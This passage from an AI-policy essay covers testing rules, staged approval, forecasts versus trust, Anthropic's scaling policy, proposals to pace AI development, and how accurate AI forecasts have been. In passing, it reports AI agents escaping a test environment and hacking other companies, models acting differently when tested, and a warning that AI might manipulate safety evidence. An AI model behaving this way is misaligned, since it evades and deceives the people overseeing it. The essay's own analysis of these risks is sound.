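Civilian rules have gone further in making testing a condition of use. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. That would include many decisions on benefits. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world. If the supplier won't share its code or model, the agency has to test by other means, such as querying the system and examining its answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices or stop using the systems.

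The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, so it evidently treats faster adoption as compatible with testing first. But it doesn't cover national security systems, it exempts limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical operations.

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar approach for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 9 requires developers to test such a system before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, partly because the technical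 standards that would show companies how to comply were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Neither text sets a pass mark. An American agency could test a benefits system, find that it makes more errors than the agency's staff, and still judge the risk acceptable. A duty to test produces evidence, but someone still has to decide how good the results must be.

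### Permission in stages

An obvious objection to withholding trust is that it will keep useful systems out of use. Some benefits appear only at scale, and a test strict enough to settle every doubt might take longer than a model stays on the market. This is a strong objection to a rule that allows nothing until everything is proven, but a much weaker one if each permission is granted once there is evidence to support it.

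The benefits office can start by dividing up the work. Suppose that 40,000 of its 100,000 yearly claims are simple renewals, and that a silent trial finds the system better than the staff at these and worse at everything else:

| Who decides | Errors on renewals | Errors on other claims | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| System decides everything | 400 | 5,600 | 6,000 |
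| System decides renewals only | 400 | 3,200 | 3,600 |

On these invented figures, the office does better by trusting the system only with renewals than by trusting it with everything or nothing, and it doesn't need a forecast to do so. The office still has to work out statistically how many claims the trial must include, but it doesn't have to wait for a system that beats its staff overall.

#### Accelerated approval

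Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to provisionally approve drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trials fail.

A benchmark score resembles a surrogate measure such as tumour shrinkage, because it is quick to obtain and probably related to what people care about. Even when the FDA accepts a surrogate measure, the company must test the drug it wants to sell. The FDA does not approve this year's drug on a forecast that next year's will shrink tumours faster.

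The confirmatory evidence has often been disappointing. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 uses of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them (43%). The FDA nevertheless gave full approval to 29, including at least nine for which the trials had shown neither benefit. Ten were withdrawn, and seven still had no final decision after a median of more than six years.

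Delay is also common. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023.

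Accelerated approval may still be justified despite these figures. A trial can fail to detect a real benefit, and a patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment may reasonably accept a drug that works less than half the time. That argument is weaker for the benefits office, whose claimants already have caseworkers. But the record shows that once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry with a test that could end those sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, and by speeding up withdrawals. An office that grants an AI system provisional permission could go further by making the permission expire on a fixed date unless the results arrive.

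#### Changes authorised in advance

Suppliers may replace an AI system's model several times a year, which poses another problem for testing. If every update needs a full review, users may have to keep using an older, worse version. Under the 2022 law, the FDA can address this for medical devices through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer submits with the device.

In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer for a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds tumours on scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new type of scanner, provided that the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of test images. If the update passes, the company can release it without asking the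 FDA again. The permission does not cover an update that fails the test or a change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease.

This mechanism comes closest to what supporters of early deployment want, because it gives permission for versions that do not exist yet. But the FDA authorises a test in advance, and each new version has to pass it. A forecast can help the manufacturer decide which changes to plan for, and if the forecast is wrong, the update fails the test and stays unreleased. The test itself is the weak point, because a company that reuses the same images too often may end up with software tuned to those images, much as developers can tune models to a benchmark.

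### Work that can be checked piece by piece

People can check some work without trusting the system that produced it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language it was written in and its mathematical library, certified it as correct the next day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

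They could do this so quickly because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A small program called the kernel confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or an erratic language model wrote the line, and however many failed attempts came before. This leaves people with far less to check than 17 million lines. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. They also rely on the kernel being correct, which they can test with independently written checkers.

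So mathematicians could accept the proof at once, without judging how reliable Claude is, because the checker had verified it. The proof is excellent evidence of Claude's capability, but it doesn't justify accepting Claude's next answer unchecked.

Other fields have partial checkers. A program can confirm that a passport form has no empty fields, or recalculate a benefit from a claimant's recorded income. Programmers can test new code, but passing the tests shows only that the code works in the cases they cover. Even a formal proof that software meets its specification is little help if the specification is wrong. Checking an agent's final product doesn't reveal what else the agent did, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

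No program can compute whether an illness prevents a claimant from working, and a caseworker who wants to check the system's decision has to read most of the file. If deciding a claim takes 40 minutes and checking a decision takes 30, then checking every decision saves only a quarter of the time, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake may start to skim. Much professional work is similarly hard to check, including medical diagnosis, hiring and legal advice. Sometimes the right answer never emerges. An employer, for example, doesn't learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

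Actions that take effect at once are the hardest case, because a check afterwards comes too late. When a soldier must confirm a weapon's proposed target before it fires, the soldier provides a check beforehand, though an imperfect one. A fully autonomous weapon fires without that check.

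## The case for letting forecasts justify precautions but not trust

On this view, a forecast of AI progress can justify a safeguard even when it is too weak to justify relying on a system. Amodei, for example, refused in February to let Claude choose military targets because it was not reliable enough, and in November he asked for new laws because AI is advancing too fast to build safely at full speed.

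### Why one probability can support opposite decisions

An unnecessary precaution often does much less harm than misplaced trust. Suppose the head of the invented benefits office thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will match skilled professionals at medical paperwork within two years. If it does, fraudsters will be able to forge medical evidence well enough to fool caseworkers, and the office will lose $20 million. An AI system will also then be able to decide claims as well as the caseworkers do.

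The office can spend $1 million to set up a way to confirm each document with the doctor who signed it, which would prevent three-quarters of the fraud. It can also dismiss its caseworkers now and sign a long contract for an AI system. That would save $5 million if the forecast is right, but cost $20 million in wrong decisions and rehiring if it is wrong.

| Decision | Expected gain | Expected cost | Worth it if the chance exceeds |
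|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm documents | 30% × 75% × $20m = $4.5m | $1m | 6.7% |
| Dismiss caseworkers | 30% × $5m = $1.5m | 70% × $20m = $14m | 80% |

The last column comes from two general conditions, where p is the chance that the forecast is right:

> take the precaution if p > C / (r × L)
>
> hand over authority if p > H / (G + H)

C is the cost of the precaution, L is the harm it guards against, and r is the share of that harm the precaution prevents. G is the gain from handing over authority if the forecast is right, and H is the loss if it is wrong. The office should confirm documents and keep its caseworkers at any probability between 6.7% and 80%, so it doesn't have to settle whether the true figure is 20% or 60%.

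This result depends on the costs, not on whether a measure is called a precaution. If confirming documents cost $16 million, the office should refuse even if it were certain of the fraud, because confirming them could save only $15 million. A small trial that the office can end in a day might be worth running at even odds. Reversibility also matters, because an office that keeps its caseworkers can still replace them next year if the evidence is good. The table understates the case for waiting because it leaves out the value of keeping that choice open, which economists call *option value*.

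A forecast about future systems is relevant to guarding against forgery, because those systems would produce the forgeries. It isn't relevant to whether we should hand decisions to the system on sale today, because the forecast isn't about that system.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma" facing governments. As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little carries its own risks. AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Test results can also mislead, because some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

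Slow institutions make the dilemma worse. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If a law takes three years to pass, legislators who wait for conclusive evidence of a harm before they start will leave people exposed to it for three more years.

The dilemma is much milder when an institution is deciding whether to trust a system, because it can usually wait. A benefits office, for example, can usually leave the work with its caseworkers while it gathers evidence about the system.

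### If-then commitments

One response to the dilemma is to agree on a safeguard now and apply it only if a later finding calls for it. Anthropic built its original safety policy from such "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed a stated threshold, such as having biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, stricter safeguards had to be in place. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or already had the safeguards that threshold required.

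People who disagree about the forecast can still sign the same commitment, because those who think the threshold is 30 years away give up very little and those who expect it next year get protection. They can also agree on the terms before anyone knows which company will lose money.

The weakness of such a commitment is that it takes effect when breaking it is most tempting. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models outran its safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also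 means outsiders had little reason to rely on the promise.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. That may well be true, but every developer can give the same reason for carrying on. So if-then commitments on this scale probably need a government to enforce them.

#### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The current policy still has thresholds, and a forecast can trigger one of them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company crosses its threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways:

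- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It sees "dramatic acceleration". This means that it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, that automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubled progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods together normally have the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine each year. With doubled progress, the yearly multiple would be 81 (nine times nine).

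Anthropic need not wait until progress has doubled, because the threshold uses the word "expects". The causal requirement is also easy to meet, since automation only has to be a plausible explanation. Such low standards of proof would be reckless for granting authority, but they make sense here because crossing the threshold mainly brings more scrutiny. Outside experts must review the company's risk report if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match them, delaying development if necessary.

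Models gain no new authority by crossing the threshold. Anthropic warns that by then AI systems may produce much of the research behind its risk assessments, and that developers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. The company is therefore supposed to check its models' work more carefully as it finds them more capable.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before, but it could be 1.3 or 3 times as fast, which leaves room for it to be below or above the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it specified that if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant, the threshold has not been crossed. This is a sensible rule for detecting runaway acceleration.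 But Anthropic both defines the threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, and it revised the definition in April as well as July.

### Proposals to pace AI development

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

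The open letter from frontier AI employees asked for an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter, arguing that acceleration may at some point become so fast that the world needs to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork, coordination will fail or require much worse methods.

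The prisoner's dilemma explains why the groundwork matters. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race. But each does better by racing, whatever the others do, unless it can confirm that they have slowed down too. Developing a way to confirm this requires little sacrifice compared with a slowdown, and it can go unused if the forecast turns out wrong.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and outlines legislation based on five principles:

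1. requirements to assess risks
2. testing and auditing
3. evaluators embedded inside AI companies
4. speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
5. pacing the most advanced development

The first three produce evidence, so they would be useful even if progress stopped tomorrow. The speed limit depends on a forecast, but like an if-then commitment, it restricts nobody until AI starts improving itself quickly. Amodei suggests that a company might wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. That is shorter than the 3.6 months METR's time horizon currently takes to double, so evaluators would have to work fast.

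The fifth principle has the largest downside, because it can slow useful work even if the danger never appears. Amodei nevertheless rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep AI's benefits, thinks authoritarian states must not get ahead, and believes careful developers can build AI safely.

### Objections

#### The forecasts are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most thorough case against basing policy on these forecasts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and observation. Nobody has comparable data or an established theory for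 AI catastrophes, so the estimates rest on personal judgment. Forecasters can show that their judgment is good by predicting many ordinary events, but this is weak evidence that they can tell a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 0.01% chance.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, meaning measures that limit harm across many possible futures, such as more secure software, better incident reporting and stronger public health systems. It also warns that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, drastic controls would make the world less safe for no benefit.

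This objection seriously weakens the case for any precaution whose value depends on the exact probability. If informed people put the chance of a disaster anywhere between 0.01% and 10%, they cannot use the 6.7% break-even point in the benefits example to decide. A large enough imagined loss can also make any measure look worthwhile, however tiny the probability. But the objection barely affects the case for measures that are worthwhile at almost any probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The objection also applies less to the pace of progress, which researchers can measure, than to the chance that rapid progress ends in catastrophe.

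Resilience also takes time. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes an urgent effort to fix critical weaknesses that AI systems had found in the software behind the internet. He expects other dangerous capabilities to require similar, overlapping efforts. Axios reports that Altman defended pacing in July as a way to give society "enough time" to harden. If he is right, some pacing may be necessary for resilience to work. But society will have that time anyway if AI's effects spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

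#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Here the charge is that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit most. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

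It is reasonable to worry that regulation could protect large AI companies from new competitors. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would barely affect a company with billions in revenue but might prevent a start-up from opening. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would add little to its costs. Support from rivals doesn't remove this worry, because all the large companies could gain from keeping out new ones.

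The charge fits the speed limit less well. If developers had to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, the rule would first hold back the company with the strongest model and give its rivals a chance to catch up. According to Mills, many people think that company is Anthropic. Anthropic's policy also calls for sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Whether the law would entrench Anthropic depends on details such as how large a developer must be before it applies, and legislators have good reason not to let Anthropic set that threshold. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the proposals closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

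#### The charge of inconsistency

Critics can also say that this view is inconsistent, because a forecast too uncertain to justify trusting AI should also be too uncertain to justify restricting it.

The two conditions in the benefits example answer the general objection, because decisions with different consequences need different levels of confidence. The rule also applies to hopeful forecasts, which justify cheap preparation such as redesigning forms so that a later AI system can read them.

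The charge succeeds against people who count the risks of trust but ignore those of restrictions. A five-year halt to AI research could delay medical treatments until it is too late for some patients, so it needs much stronger evidence than an incident hotline does. Even the wait of 60 to 90 days can slow progress. If a company would otherwise build a much stronger model every six months, adding two or three months to each cycle would slow its progress by a quarter to a third.

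Precautions can be hard to reverse as well. An agency with power to block training may keep that power after the danger has passed, and a developer that stops alone may never regain its influence. Legislators can reduce the first problem by making the agency's power expire unless they renew it. The second problem is harder to solve, and Anthropic gives it as the reason for making its strongest promises depend on what its competitors do.

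### Whether to give superintelligent AI decision-making power

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Much of the argument concerned what Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believe. On 25 November, Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to AI. Amodei replied the same day. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) and *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the reaction.

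| Party | What they said publicly | What others reported or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Giving AI control of government is "a terrible idea", but his view of letting it complete whole tasks is "mixed" | Some rivals see a handover as part of his worldview (Mills) |
| Anthropic | It trains Claude not to undermine human oversight | A consensus among some employees favours a handover (Mills) |
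| Altman | A gradual handover of society's future is a "terrible idea" (Castro) | He was aiming at Anthropic, which he did not name |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief | "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" | He was also aiming at Anthropic, which he did not name |

Altman and Amodei condemned the idea in the same two words, so their stated positions on government are very close. They disagree more about each other's sincerity. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

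Amodei's earlier remarks are harder to classify. He told the New York Times in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". This fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. In a 2024 essay he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think is worth rewarding in people, which sounds much more like governing. He presented it as one possibility and said the system could derive its values from humans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his past remarks.

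Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's denial is consistent with his public record. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) relies partly on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Those statements are better evidence about opinion within the company than about whether Amodei is sincere.

Some confusion comes from treating a prediction as a recommendation. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who sees no alternative to rule by a superintelligent AI but says, "It's not my preferred outcome". Someone can expect a handover and still work to prevent it, but preventing it requires a plan, and Mowshowitz argues that no company has one. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

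Amodei opposes government by AI mainly because it would lack legitimacy, and he compares it to an efficient autocracy. That objection would apply even if AI governed well. The expected-loss argument adds a second objection, that people might be unable to take the power back. If the loss from a mistake were a thousand times the gain from being right, they would need to be more than 99.9% sure before handing it over. AI's success at curing diseases or driving safely couldn't make them that sure, because it would show only how AI behaves while people can still overrule it. The same is true of a trial run of government by AI that people could end.

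## How accurate AI forecasts have been

How much weight a forecast of AI progress deserves depends partly on how accurate earlier forecasts were. For decades, most predictions were informal and had vague targets, so few could be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, those made by experts looked no different from those made by non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed. Since 2022, researchers have asked large groups for exact numbers and dates, and some of those dates have now passed.

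### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for a tournament on threats to humanity. They included experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

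Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI, especially in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score AI reached, and experts 21.4%. Across these two questions and two language benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

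The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So a general habit of underrating new technology doesn't fully explain their mistake about AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed no change. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which both formulas work well. The result is a reason to doubt individual judgment, but only a weak reason to think that AI trends in particular will continue.

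### The survey on 2025 progress

The AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. They were an unusually bullish group. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
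| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

The scores in brackets include o3, an OpenAI model whose results the AI Digest added several weeks after the survey opened. The FrontierMath forecast seems less remarkable with o3 included, because predicting a rise from 24% to 40% takes much less foresight than predicting a rise from 2% to 40%.

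Forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and 20 points too low on Cybench. Based on forecasters' reasons, Epoch AI infers that many judged Cybench by how hard it seemed instead of extending its existing trend, and expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error to nearly 13 points.

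Even these forecasters badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year, but the three companies were earning $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of the gap. The forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when only about 0.6% did.

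### Cotra's forecast of software time horizons

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best AI model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. She gave a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours. When she made the forecast, the best model measured had a time horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given slightly under 20 hours, but she went a little higher because progress might have sped up.

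Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated the time horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so a single doubling in the remaining ten months would reach the 24 hours she had forecast. The model had also solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take people more than eight hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours, which would take about three doublings.

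The 12-hour estimate could not refute her forecast by itself, because its wide confidence interval contained her whole range. She relied more on how much time was left, and on the fact that agents had already completed some precisely specified programs that would take people weeks or months. METR found horizons above 16 hours hard to measure, so the original forecast may never be scored exactly.

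In January she had also given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by December, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. She reviewed all ten in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had probably done three of the easier tasks, including solving the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, mathematics good enough for a top journal, though she had doubts about whether it could write the paper well. If her probabilities were exactly right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. So the probabilities look reasonable, even though she thinks AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected.

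AI was ahead of her expectations in mathematics but only in line with them in organising events. She could not tell whether an agent could yet plan a child's birthday party. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off, and she expected agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter greatly there.

### Todd's review

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with his own forecasts and other people's. Many of those forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One round, *Wave 2* (2025), included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

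Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but his own forecasts for two benchmarks were also far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
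| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

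The last row shows the largest miss. The researchers answered the survey in December 2024, and it gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example of the kind of result in question. Todd cites one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which AI seems to have solved in September 2026. He had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also thought in percentage points, although a model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark has improved about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%.

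Company leaders, by contrast, mostly expected progress too soon. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months actually took six to 18. He calls this only a little too optimistic, which is fair compared with a miss of 28 years. But 18 months is three times as long as six, and an employer who dismissed staff because of such a forecast could be short of them for a year.

Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates, because by October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too optimistic. A forecast of 32% is still far too low when the score is 94%, but the balance of errors could look a little more even in January 2027.

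### Predictions about jobs and unsupervised work

Dated predictions that AI will take over a job have a worse record, usually because they are too early. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent public predictions. The only one that came true was about a test, the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, that AI would write 90% of code by then, and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Predictions about self-driving cars have a similar record. The predicted changes may still come, and a list like this doesn't show whether a prediction was early by a year or by decades.

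The contrast with benchmarks is partly due to who made the predictions. The benchmark forecasts above are mostly medians from large groups, whereas the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims by individuals, some of whom were selling AI. When Todd looked at more careful forecasters, he found that most had expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Loud sceptics have also been wrong, including Ed Zitron, who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in a November 2024 talk. Luu checked the talk in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found that Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025.

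Part of the contrast is probably real, though. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the date a capability first exists, the date people widely use it and the date it changes the economy. Someone forecasting a benchmark result has to get only the first date right. Someone predicting the end of a profession also has to judge whether the system can handle unusual cases, who will be liable for its mistakes and how fast employers will reorganise.

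Rapidly growing revenue shows that people find AI useful sooner than forecasters expected, but not that they use its work without checking it. A programmer who reviews every line an AI assistant writes still pays for the assistant.

#### Dates that keep moving

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), however, later used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research to calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

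Their date for replacing programmers has also moved a lot. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute this partly to new data. But Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would, so the date remains uncertain even if time horizons are growing fairly steadily.

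Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. The essay correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, for example, but wrongly predicted a great surge in AI propaganda.

### How much the record can prove

The scored questions are a biased sample of what people want to know about AI. Researchers build benchmarks that current models mostly fail, so scores have a lot of room to rise. Forecasters also prefer questions with clear answers. Cotra admits that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

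Many of the misses are really one miss counted several times. If the tournament's four AI questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply odds of about 1 in 32,000 against all four results happening:

> 0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003

The four results weren't independent, because better general models raise scores on every test at once. If a gold medal always came with the other three results, the joint probability could be as high as 2.3%. The forecasts still missed badly, but the miss is much closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

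Most of the record also covers only one to three years, during a period of fast and sometimes accelerating progress. Anyone who leaned towards faster progress would have scored well in those years, whatever their reasons, and would do badly if progress slowed. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to people's views on the risks by 2100. We also can't correct today's forecasts simply by making every date earlier, because forecasters have already learned from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his by the end of 2025.

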